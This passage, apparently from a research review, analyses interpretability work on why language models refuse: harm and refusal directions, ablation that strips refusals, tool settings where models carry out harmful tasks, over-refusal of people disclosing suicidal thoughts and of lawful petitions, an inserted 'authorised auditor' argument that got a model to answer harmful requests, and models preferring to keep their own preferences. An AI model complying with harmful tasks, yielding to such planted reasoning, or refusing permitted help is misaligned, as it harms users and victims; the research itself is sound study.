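The models' activations still distinguished harmful tasks from harmless ones. In pairs of tool requests, one harmful and one harmless, a harm direction computed from conversations ranked the harmful request higher 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 81% for Llama-3.1-8B, which refused only 10% of harmful tasks when told to use the tools. A direction that recorded only whether the model refused would have scored about 55% at best, so the harm direction must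 carry other information about harm.

Rodríguez and colleagues then compared requests with the same measurement along a shared harm direction. Models were less likely to refuse these requests when they had tools, especially when the measurement was low. The researchers conclude that tools change how detecting harm leads to refusal, without reducing how much harm a model detects.

The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. In the seven models that use all their parameters on every token, 81% to 100% of requests measured lower on harm with tools than without. The researchers discount this because activations moved about as far along random directions. That shows the shift wasn't specific to harm, but any later layer that uses the harm direction would still get a lower value as input. Comparing requests with equal measurements only partly solves the problem, because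 the best direction for measuring harm differed between the two settings.

Whatever the cause, this is a serious problem for the disposition claim. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused equally often in conversation, which gave no indication that one would refuse 10% of the time with tools and the other 78%.

It is also evidence against the value claim. Someone who cared about the victim of a threatening email should be at least as reluctant to send it as to describe how to send it. The model may have taken the tools as a sign that somebody had authorised the task, but the instructions also told it to "use your own judgment about which requests to carry out".

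The refusals in conversation did not follow harm closely either. The models also refused some harmless tasks and gave harm as a reason. The share of harmless tasks refused this way ranged from 5% for Llama-3.1-70B to 53% for gpt-oss-20b.

### Are the two directions aligned or independent?

Rodríguez and colleagues found that the harm and refusal directions in their models were closely aligned, with a cosine similarity that was 76% to 97% of the highest value that noise in the estimates allowed. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found a similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also reports weak similarity between harmfulness directions and directions related to refusal.

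The most likely explanation is that the researchers measured at different positions. Zhao and colleagues read harm at the end of the user's instruction, whereas Rodríguez and colleagues read both harm and refusal at the last position before the reply. By then, the model's internal state already partly reflects whether it will refuse. The model refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones, so the average difference between the two kinds of request includes a lot of refusal signal.

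Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, the first for harm and the second for refusal. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests produce (1, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), so the harm direction is (1, 0). At the end of the prompt, the second number becomes 5 if the model is about to refuse and stays at 0 otherwise. Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones.

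| Direction | Calculation | Difference | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, end of instruction | (1, 0) − (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Harm, end of prompt | (1, 4.5) − (0, 0.5) | (1, 4) | 0.97 |
| Refusal, end of prompt (harmful requests only) | (1, 5) − (1, 0) | (0, 5) | 1 |

For the same model, the similarity between the harm and refusal directions is 0 or 0.97, depending on where we read harm. If the model refused only half of the harmful requests, the 0.97 would fall to 0.89. In the tool study, the two directions were least similar in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, which also refused least when told to use tools. This fits the explanation, but eight models are too few to confirm it.

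Rodríguez and colleagues define their harm direction with the same subtraction that Arditi and colleagues used to find their refusal direction. Two papers could therefore use different names for nearly the same direction, which adds to the confusion.

Depth in the network also matters, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions are most alike around the twelfth layer and least alike in the late layers. Rodríguez and colleagues measured at the deepest layer they examined, so based on depth alone we would expect the directions to be less alike in their results.

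The choice of prompts can also change how similar two directions appear. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, compared a direction for politically sensitive topics with one for safety refusals. In the model Yi-1.5-9B, their similarity was 0.83 when he estimated the safety direction from eight pairs of prompts and 0.06 when he used 120.

Even a similarity of zero wouldn't show that recognising harm and refusing are unconnected. Wollschläger and colleagues found that directions at right angles can affect each other in later layers. Adding the harmfulness direction also caused refusals in Zhao's experiments. Recognising harm normally contributes to refusing, but each can occur without the other.

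### When refusing is the harmful response

In the cases discussed so far, refusing was the safe response whenever a request really was harmful. It may not be safe when someone tells a model that they are having suicidal thoughts but isn't asking for help with self-harm, a situation that Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied in *Risk and Refusal*. Guidance on suicide prevention recommends acknowledging the person's distress, staying engaged and connecting them with support, so a model that declines to respond may leave them worse off.

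The researchers tested eight models on posts from three collections of social media disclosures. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, declined to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts. An AI judge also checked each reply for 29 possible problems, such as ignoring what the person had said or giving inaccurate information.

For two of the models, the researchers computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out anything about suicide or self-harm, and then removed it. They also tried giving the models a response protocol written with clinicians, along with labels describing each post. These are the results for a set of Reddit posts that included every post the model had originally refused:

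| Model and condition | Declined to engage | Reply had a problem | Reply named the risk of suicide or self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, unaltered | 35% | 45% | 50% |
| Phi-4-mini, direction removed | 19% | 71% | 38% |
| Phi-4-mini, clinicians' protocol | 2% | 3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unaltered | 34% | 48% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direction removed | 0% | 72% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, clinicians' protocol | 1% | 3% | 100% |

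The mediation claim holds up very well here, since a direction computed without any examples about suicide helped cause refusals of people in distress. But this result makes it harder to treat the direction as concern for people's safety. Someone with that concern would refuse to help build a bomb but would stay with a person in crisis, whereas this mechanism pushes the model to decline in both cases.

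Removing the mechanism usually made the models' replies worse, so it didn't make the models more caring either. Reducing refusals was only part of why the clinicians' protocol helped. When the researchers restored the part of Phi-4-mini's refusal signal that the protocol had suppressed, the model refused more often, but only 4% of its replies had a problem.

The last column bears on a test suggested earlier, which was to remove a refusal direction and see whether the model still warned people about danger. The models mentioned the danger less often after the removal. We can't tell from the percentages whether the direction contributes to how much attention a model pays to danger, or whether the models had simply mentioned suicide as part of refusing, so that the mention disappeared along with the refusal.

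Caring people sometimes avoid the subject of suicide because they are afraid of making things worse, and the models might likewise have meant well but not known what to do. The protocol's success is consistent with this, but the protocol would also help a model that had no concern for the person and was good at following instructions. The ratings also came from an AI judge, so they don't show whether a person in distress would feel supported.

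### Refusing because of a policy

Some refusals have little to do with harm. China requires companies that offer generative AI to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, asked models for help with lawful, nonviolent political activities such as organising a petition. They changed only the names of the cities and the government in each request.

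Four models developed in China refused 86% of the requests when the place was China, 24% when it was a foreign democracy and 29% when it was fictional. For example, Kimi helped plan a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and directed the user to official channels.

It would be strange to say that these models care about preventing harm from petitions, but only in China. A better argument is that refusing could protect the user, since organising a petition may be more dangerous in Beijing than in Atlanta. This might explain why models developed in the United States also refused 23% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy.

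But the Chinese models also refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people in support of a government, even though this kind of organising should be much safer for the user. This also counts against the idea that they value loyalty to the government, since a loyal supporter would presumably help. A learned rule against organising people explains the refusals better. Liu and colleagues did not examine the models' training, so they can't say whether regulation, cautious developers or the training data produced the pattern.

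Frank computed a direction for politically sensitive topics in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. When he removed it from four of them, they stopped refusing political questions. Removing unrelated directions, such as one for formality, had little effect. Researchers have the same kind of evidence for the direction that mediates refusals of harmful requests. If such evidence were enough to show that a model values people's safety, it would also be enough to show that these models value censorship.

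Three of the four models then gave mostly or partly accurate answers. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, often described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. So its direction seems to have encoded knowledge about the topic as well as a signal to refuse, which we could not have learned from the refusals alone.

The political and safety directions were nearly at right angles in four of the five models that Frank compared. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, they were very similar when he used a narrow set of political prompts and much less similar when he used a broader set. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) provide behavioural evidence for the same separation. They removed a Qwen model's refusals on political topics, and it still refused harmful requests. These models don't seem to treat politically sensitive questions as just a kind of harmful request.

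A model can also enforce a policy without refusing. Qwen3-8B refused 4 of Frank's 16 political questions in Chinese, and the newer Qwen3.5-4B refused none. But another AI model gave Qwen3.5-4B's answers the highest possible score for following the Chinese Communist Party's account of events. That AI rater tended to rate answers as more politically slanted than human raters did. Even so, counting only refusals would have made the newer model look less censored.

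### Four combinations

We can sort all these cases by whether the model recognises a request as harmful and whether it refuses:

| Combination | Example | Content claim (refusal responds to harm) | Disposition claim | Value claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises harm and refuses | A request for a bomb, in conversation | Supports it, if the model answers harmless requests on similar topics | Supports it for similar requests in the same setting | Fits concern for people, but also a learned rule |
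| Recognises harm and doesn't refuse | A harmful task with tools available | Weakens it, because recognising harm wasn't enough for refusal | Counts against it in that setting | Counts against it, unless engaging is the caring response |
| Doesn't recognise harm and refuses | A harmless request that the model wrongly declines | Counts against it, because something else caused the refusal | Leaves it open, since a model could refuse everything harmful and more | Suggests that concern about harm didn't cause this refusal |
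| Doesn't recognise harm and doesn't refuse | A cake recipe, or a harmful request in disguise | Supports it in both cases, since nothing registered as harmful | Counts against it if the request was harmful | Says little, since a caring person can also miss a danger |

Political refusals probably belong in the third row, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the models represented a petition in Beijing as harmful. If the models did, those refusals would belong in the first row and would reflect a strange view of what counts as harm. Disclosures of suicidal thoughts can fall in the first or second row, and the second is better, provided that the model responds well.

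Sorting cases this way depends on knowing what a model recognises, which is easy to overestimate. Frank's probes separated politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones with perfect accuracy, but they did equally well with food and technology, and even with shuffled labels. With thousands of numbers per activation and only 48 prompts, a probe can always separate the prompts, however they are labelled. A better test is whether a probe works on a topic it wasn't trained on, and Frank's probes mostly did. Zhao's comparison is also stronger than a simple probe, because the reference groups excluded the model's mistakes.

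The gap between recognising harm and refusing doesn't by itself show that a model has no values. A smoker can know that cigarettes are dangerous and want to stay healthy, but still light one. Representationalist accounts of valuing require something like the state that Zhao and colleagues found, because a model can't act out of concern about harm unless it represents harm. But a value also requires a connection between recognising harm and deciding what to do. The tool study suggests that this connection can weaken when the setting changes.

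The second row, which includes cases where deployed models recognise a transgression and proceed, is therefore the most informative for the value claim. If an instruction had merely outweighed a model's concern, the model's work might show some reluctance. In a separate test, Rodríguez and colleagues let models work on harmful tasks over several turns. When a model called the harmful tool, it met between 46% and 89% of the task's criteria on average, depending on the model. The higher scores suggest little reluctance. The lowest came from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest models, and may reflect a lack of ability.

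## What the refusal decision responds to and where it came from

A model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so its decision to refuse doesn't use everything it represents. What the decision does use matters for the content claim, because a refusal mechanism that responded to who might get hurt, and how badly, would be much closer to a value than one that responded to the word "bomb".

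### The contrast problem

When researchers find a direction by comparing two sets of prompts, the direction reflects every difference between the sets, including unintended ones. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on steering models towards particular words, lists length, syntax, overlapping vocabulary, answer format and task framing as examples of unintended differences.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for harm and one for whether the prompt is a command. If the harmful prompts are all commands, (1, 1), and the harmless ones are all questions, (0, 0), subtracting the harmless activation from the harmful one gives the direction (1, 1). A harmless command, (0, 1), and a harmful question, (1, 0), then have the same projection onto this direction.

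The distortion can be large. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares two sets of directions for the same ten concepts, one computed from examples with a natural mix of topics and the other from examples of which about 90% came from one group of topics. With the skewed examples, one method's directions had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction for the topic, and their steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

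Refusal research may have the same problem. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) follows Arditi and colleagues in taking harmful requests from one public collection and harmless requests from another. The two sets probably differ in style and subject as well as in harmfulness.

An experiment posted on an online forum tried to separate the effect of harmful content from that of grammar. It used 20 groups of four sentences and measured all 80 along a direction in each of nine models. One group contained a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, a command to write one on making a candle, and two statements about what bombs and candles are. Grammar scored 0.638 and harmful content 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of the variation each factor explains. In Llama-3.1-8B, the bomb command measured 0.944 and the candle command 0.957.

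The post's conclusion that the refusal direction is about grammar and not danger goes too far. The post's direction came from pairs of opening phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", whereas Arditi and colleagues derived theirs by comparing harmful and harmless requests. The experiment also only measured activations, so it doesn't show that this direction controls refusal. Even a direction that did control refusal should distinguish commands from statements, because a statement about bombs contains no request to refuse.

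In a second test, whose result is harder to dismiss, the post's author computed a new direction from 20 pairs of commands that differed only in the dangerous part. Grammar still explained far more of the variation along that direction than content did (0.613 against 0.006). So even carefully matched prompts don't guarantee a direction that measures what the researcher wanted.

The researcher's problem also arises in training, because a model trained on refused and answered requests can learn any difference between the two groups. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give the examples "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which share the word "shoot". They split the refusals used in training into a stock statement of refusal and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Training on the stock statements made models rely on superficial cues. Training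 on the explanations alone led to fewer refusals of harmless requests, with about the same level of safety. So even a perfectly measured refusal mechanism might respond to superficial cues rather than to harm.

### Swapping parts of matched requests

A better way to learn what refusal responds to is to change one part of what the model represents and see whether the decision changes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) does this with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2.

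To find the model's moral content, Reblitz-Richardson first compared moral and neutral passages from three collections: stories about everyday actions, fables, and short first-person statements. In a typical pair, the moral passage describes a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist, and the neutral one describes a driver who slows down behind a cyclist and waits for the light. Each collection gave one direction, and these three directions, together with all their mixtures, form the "moral subspace". For the main experiment, Reblitz-Richardson used the same kind of contrast to build moral subspaces with 1, 3, 8 and 16 directions.

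The second step used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help handling the employer's funds honestly. While the model processed one request, Reblitz-Richardson replaced part of its activations with those from the other and measured how far this shifted the activations along the refusal direction just before the model replied. If swapping everything caused a shift of 10 and swapping only the moral subspace caused a shift of 2.4, the moral subspace would account for 0.24 of the effect.

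A second outcome was the change along a direction for moral judgement, found by comparing activations before the model approved of something with those before it disapproved.

| Moral directions swapped | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Swapping more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside even the largest moral subspace. A single harm direction, computed from harmful and harmless requests, accounted for 0.33 of the effect on refusal, more than all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a harm signal and not on most of the moral content the model uses to judge right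 and wrong.

The evidence is stronger for what does not affect refusal than for what does. The harm direction explains one-third of the effect. Some of the rest could come from vocabulary and tone, because a request about embezzling differs from a request about honest bookkeeping in these as well as in harm.

A narrow response to harm is also weaker evidence against the value claim than it might seem. Someone can care a great deal about people getting hurt and very little about loyalty or fairness. We would expect that person's refusals to follow harm and not morality in general, but they would still reflect a value, though a narrow one. It would be more worrying if the harm signal ignored facts that matter to harm itself, such as whether the person affected has consented. The experiment didn't test this.

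Reblitz-Richardson also edited the refusal direction out of the model's weights. The refusal rate on a set of harmful and borderline requests fell from 0.25 to 0.00, while accuracy on questions about moral judgement fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. The model's moral judgement was nearly unchanged, but it no longer led the model to refuse any of the requests.

### How far the OLMo-3 result goes

The swapping experiment measured something inside the model and did not record whether the model refused. OLMo-3 also refuses fairly rarely. Reblitz-Richardson wrote a series of requests that rose in severity from planning a monthly budget to laundering the proceeds of a crime, and the model refused only about 17% of the most severe ones.

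The refusal results come from 42 pairs of requests, which is too few to establish whether refusal and judgement respond differently to moral content. In one direct test, moral content accounted for 0.21 more of the effect on judgement than of the effect on refusal, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be enough. The case for a real difference therefore rests on the finding that refusal levelled off in the original 23 pairs and again in 19 new ones, although the evidence from the new pairs was weaker.

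In a second kind of ablation, Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the activations at a single layer instead of editing the weights. Surprisingly, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%, because the model refused 33 requests it had previously answered and answered 17 it had previously refused. Removing random directions changed none of these decisions. The direction clearly affects refusal, but at that layer refusal can't simply increase with the strength of the direction.

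Removing the moral judgement direction in the same way made the model refuse 12 more requests and answer none that it had previously refused. This may mean that moral judgement influences refusal in OLMo-3 after all, or that the direction happens to lie close to the refusal mechanism. Reblitz-Richardson leaves the question open.

### Three other models

Llama-3.1-8B gave nearly the opposite result. Moral content accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of that on judgement, while a single harm direction accounted for 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Reblitz-Richardson took these measurements at the twelfth layer because Llama's refusal decision seems to form before the sixteenth, where the first measurements were made. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) lists measuring too late as one of six ways a failed measurement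 can return a plausible number. At the twelfth layer, OLMo-3's figures for moral content were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, so the two models differ less in this respect than the earlier table suggests.

Ablation also affected Llama differently. Removing its refusal direction lowered its refusal rate only from 90% to 47.5%, and its accuracy on moral judgement fell from 0.75 to 0.60. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 0.75. In Llama, the mechanisms behind refusal and moral judgement seem to overlap.

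For a representationalist, this is the right sort of evidence, since a value should involve a state that the model uses for more than refusing. The evidence is still limited, because answering multiple-choice questions about right and wrong involves much less than giving advice or making plans. The same model also rarely refused harmful tasks when Rodríguez and colleagues told it to use tools. A refusal decision can draw on broad moral content and still fail to operate in a new setting, so there may be strong evidence both for the content claim and against the disposition claim.

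Qwen2.5-7B fell in between. Moral content accounted for 0.54 of the effect on refusal, compared with 0.38 for harm alone, so its refusals seem to respond to more than a single harm signal. With only 19 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson could not determine whether the refusals respond as broadly as the model's moral judgements do.

The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its refusal direction resembles its harm direction, but this evidence is only correlational because Reblitz-Richardson did not run the swapping experiment on this model. Reblitz-Richardson also inserted arguments into the model's reasoning. The model refused all seven harmless requests when the inserted argument was that the request would assist a harmful act. Given an argument that the user was an authorised safety auditor, it answered six of ten harmful requests that it normally refused,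 and five of the same ten when the test was repeated.

As discussed earlier, whether a habit can belong to a value depends on whether reasons can change it. GPT-OSS meets that condition more clearly than a model whose refusals nothing can change. But the inserted reasons were bare assertions, and the model acted on them whether they favored refusing or complying. A person who cares about others can also believe a false story, though we would expect some resistance to the claim that a plainly harmless request was dangerous. The test covered only 17 requests, so it shows that reasoning can change this model's refusals but gives little evidence of how often.

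These four models differ in size, developer and training, so nobody can yet say which difference explains why refusal draws on broad moral content in one model and mostly on harm in another.

### What post-training adds

Ai2 publishes copies of OLMo-3 from many points in its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could trace where the moral subspace and the refusal direction came from. The table gives cosine similarities. The "early form" of the refusal direction is the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the model before post-training:

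| | Similarity to its own form at the end of pretraining | Similarity between the end of pretraining and the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Moral subspace | 0.869 near the start, then 0.999 | 0.757 |
| Refusal direction (early form) | 0.93 at a late stage, then 1.0 | 0.155 |

For change during post-training, the fair comparison is between 0.757 and 0.155. That contrast is large, though smaller than the one Reblitz-Richardson mainly draws between 0.999 and 0.155, which cover different periods. The first stage of post-training rotated the moral subspace by about 40 degrees, and later stages left it unchanged. The refusal direction has only a weak precursor, with a similarity of 0.155, about twice what random directions with comparable statistics would reach.

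Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. A direction for whether a statement is true worked almost equally well before and after post-training, but the refusal direction did not carry over. Removing the finished model's own refusal direction reduced its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while removing the direction found in the pretrained model reduced them only to 95%. In another series of OLMo models, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports no working refusal direction after pretraining and one that works after the first stage of post-training.

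### Models that refuse before post-training

These findings seem to conflict with *Base LLMs refuse too*, which reports that three models refused 48% of harmful requests on average after pretraining alone, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In two of them, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the pretrained model made it refuse more, and ablating that direction eliminated most of its refusals. The paper concludes that post-training strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

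The results are compatible because they concern different transfers. A direction from the finished model works in the pretrained one, but Du and colleagues found that a direction from the pretrained model mostly fails in the finished one, including in the same two model families. The contrast problem is a likely reason. Before post-training, a model refuses fewer of the harmful requests, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests mostly reflects their subject and wording. After post-training, that difference also reflects the decision to refuse.

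It is also unclear whether these "pretrained" models had already been trained on refusals. Commenters on *Base LLMs refuse too* pointed out that developers now filter pretraining data and add text written by other models, which could include refusals. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes turning harmful web pages into pretraining dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why.

Leaked refusals can't be the whole explanation, since LLaMA 1 7B also refused about half of the harmful requests and its pretraining data predates ChatGPT's release. Its refusals were short and blunt, and ablation didn't stop them. One commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that assistants in ordinary writing often decline to do harmful things. The same model would probably predict that a "henchman" has fewer scruples. If so, these refusals reflect what the model has learned about assistants and are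 weak evidence that the model itself values avoiding harm.

### Does it matter how refusal got there?

Refusal in a model like OLMo-3 could express a value of the model's, even though developers added it after the model had learned to tell right from wrong. That order of training doesn't by itself show that the refusals belong only to the developers.

The best argument for considering a mechanism's training history is that it may help determine what the mechanism represents. Chalmers discusses an information principle on which what a state represents may depend on what it correlated with during training. If developers train a model to refuse whatever a group of annotators marked as unsafe, the resulting state may represent "what annotators would mark as unsafe". That usually coincides with harm, but the two can differ where the annotators were wrong.

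How developers teach refusal also affects the mechanism that results. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three pretrained models to refuse, with largely the same data. One method supplied only example responses, another added written reasoning about whether each request was harmful, and a third taught the model to prefer good responses over bad ones. In all three models, the refusal direction from training with reasoning differed most from the other two. After training on example responses alone, Gemma 2 9B refused 36% of a set of harmless requests designed to look harmful, compared with 0.8% after training with reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B improved much less, from 60% to 43%. So how a model was trained to refuse can be a clue to whether its refusal mechanism responds to harm or to words that sound harmful.

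A value acquired late can be as genuine as one acquired early. Someone who gives up meat at 50 after visiting a slaughterhouse has known since childhood that animals can suffer, but the visit connected that knowledge to what they eat. Similarly, if post-training connected a model's existing understanding of harm to its decisions, the refusals would be new but could still express concern about harm. Anthropic hypothesizes that Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to refuse through this kind of connection.

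An early origin proves little either, since a model could have learned to refuse in pretraining by copying transcripts of another assistant.

Duplicates are also a problem for the argument from history. If a random process produced the same weights as OLMo-3, the copy would have the same dispositions and so, on the surface account, the same values. Philosophers who think that history determines what a state represents may disagree, but it would be odd to trust one model more than the other.

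A model's training history is therefore mostly indirect evidence about how its refusal mechanism connects to the rest of the model, and swapping experiments can test those connections directly. But history can also help predict how the model will respond to more training, which a test of the current model can't easily do. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differed in the last part of their pretraining. The versions refused at about the same rate after the first stage of post-training, but their rates diverged after all six went through the same second stage. A company that tested two such versions after the first stage would have had no reason to prefer either one, even though one would later refuse harmful requests more consistently.

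## What a model's choices show about its values

A refusal is only one of the choices a model makes. If a model values people's safety, this should also affect which of two outcomes it prefers and which tasks it would rather do. Researchers have collected many such choices but disagree about whether the choices are orderly enough to be evidence of values.

### Scoring outcomes

Economists infer what people want from what they choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this idea to 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair of options in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

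They then fitted a utility function, which scores outcomes so that the ones a model prefers get higher scores. Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so each outcome *x* has an average score μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The predicted probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50% and larger gaps into probabilities closer to 100%. Suppose three outcomes have average scores of 1, 0 and −0.5, and each has a variance of 0.5, so that the square root is always 1:

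| Choice | Gap in average scores | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|
| First over second | 1 | 84% |
| Second over third | 0.5 | 69% |
| First over third | 1.5 | 93% |

If the model chose the first outcome over the third about 93% of the time, these scores would fit all its choices. No scores could fit if it did so only 40% of the time, because its other two choices imply that the first outcome scores higher than the third.

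Choices that conflict like this form a cycle. Here is one with three outcomes:

| The model prefers | Over | So a utility function needs |
|---|---|---|
| A person feels very happy | A person feels happy | U(very happy) > U(happy) |
| A person feels happy | An alligator survives | U(happy) > U(alligator) |
| An alligator survives | A person feels very happy | U(alligator) > U(very happy) |

The first two rows imply that U(very happy) is greater than U(alligator), which contradicts the third. A model with these preferences would also be easy to exploit. If it would pay a cent for each swap it prefers, it could trade the alligator for the happy person, the happy person for the very happy one, and the very happy one for the alligator, losing three cents to end up where it started.

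Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had fewer cycles. In the largest models, less than 1% of randomly sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. The fitted scores also predicted some free-form answers. When the researchers asked the largest models questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the models named the highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

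"Utility Engineering" concludes that large language models have values in a meaningful sense. Some of these values are alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Refusal rates would not have revealed this, because a model can value lives unequally and still refuse every request to help kill someone.

One experiment bears on Lewis's proposal that valuing something is desiring to desire it. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare outcomes, including some in which the model's own preference between two things had reversed. Larger models were more averse to drastic reversals, so they seemed to prefer keeping the preferences they had. But the models were only comparing descriptions, and the researchers say the results don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

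A model's choices can also fit a utility function for trivial reasons. If a model always picked the longer description, its choices would never form a cycle and would fit a utility function perfectly, but it would "prefer" only more words. Armstrong and Mindermann show more generally that very different preferences can fit the same behaviour.

A model may still have values even if a utility function fits its choices poorly. A utility function requires an agent to compare every pair of outcomes, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that many decision theorists don't think rationality requires this. Someone can care deeply about both their children and their country without being able to say which matters more.

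### Making an option better

A more demanding test is whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the earlier study and made each one gradually better or worse. A model that prefers an outcome to an alternative should normally also prefer an improved version of that outcome to that alternative.

The researchers turned each outcome into a ladder of seven steps. One ladder runs from faint contentment to the most intense happiness of a person's life. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people and another model checked them, and the researchers kept 100. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, in 16 model configurations.

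When models compared two steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. When they compared the steps with a fixed alternative, they should have chosen each better step at least as often as the one below it, but this held for only 59.5% of the comparisons. In an example from MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a web summary of the study, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator. The model became less likely to choose the person at two points where the person's happiness increased.

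The figure of 59.5% sounds worse than it is, because a ladder has six upward steps and one fall anywhere counts as a failure. If falls were independent and happened on only 8% of steps, about 61% of ladders would pass. A fall also doesn't always create a cycle. A model that chose a happy person over the alligator in 18 of 20 trials and a very happy person in 16 would fail, even though it preferred both to the alligator. But Ajayi and colleagues observe that models usually chose the same way in nearly every trial, so we can't dismiss most of the failures as near-ties.

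Passing the test can also be misleading, as these results show:

| Model | Comparisons with no fall | Comparisons with a significant trend |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano, without reasoning | 25.3% | 86.1% |
| GLM-4.5 before post-training | 10.1% | 87.4% |

A model that always saved the alligator, however happy the person would be, would never show a fall. Opus 4.6 had the fewest falls, but its choices also responded least often to improvements. This might be reasonable, because some alternatives matter so much that no amount of happiness should outweigh them. It might also mean that the model took little account of how good the outcome was.

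Ajayi and colleagues did not find that larger models were more coherent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 54.1%. Reasoning first raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The average also varied widely by topic. With reasoning on, it was 89% for outcomes about life and species and 39% for those about personal freedom. A model could therefore have fairly stable preferences about lives while its other preferences were unstable. This matters for the value claim, which is about harm to people and doesn't require a complete system of values.

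### Predicting what a model will do

An interpretationist would want to know whether attributing mental states to a model helps predict its behaviour, and neither study tests this directly. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested it for beliefs in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, using 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

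For each case, a model answered 16 questions. Three asked how likely something was, such as whether a patient had the disease, and the others asked for a decision. The researchers tested whether a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, could account for all the answers. They estimated it from some answers and used it to predict the rest.

The predictions were accurate for capable models, scoring between about 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They were less accurate for weaker models, which were also more sensitive to wording. For example, telling a model to act if the probability is above a third is equivalent to telling it to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often applied different thresholds when given such equivalent instructions, while the strongest mostly did not.

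Much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Ajayi and colleagues comes from the different standards the studies apply. A model can be predictable without being perfectly orderly. Using a similar measure, Ajayi and colleagues also predicted held-out choices well, with an average score of 0.918. Shuffling the steps of the ladders lowered the score to 0.664, so the predictions depended partly on how good each outcome was.

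Smolin and Wilder's study is about beliefs, and 12 of the 16 questions told the model what costs, payoffs or threshold to use, so it provides little evidence about models' desires when nobody specifies them. But we need to know a model's beliefs to infer its desires from its actions, and the study suggests a simple way to learn them, which is to ask the model for a probability. In the best models, this gave over 90% of the predictive performance of using all the other answers.

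Suppose the model that refused to give the nurse a lethal dose estimated a 1% chance that she would poison someone and a 90% chance that the information would save her patient. Concern for people would then be a poor explanation of its refusal. This reasoning assumes that models report their beliefs about misuse as reliably as their beliefs about kidney disease. That isn't a safe assumption, because developers train models much more heavily on how to talk about misuse.

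### Stated and revealed preferences

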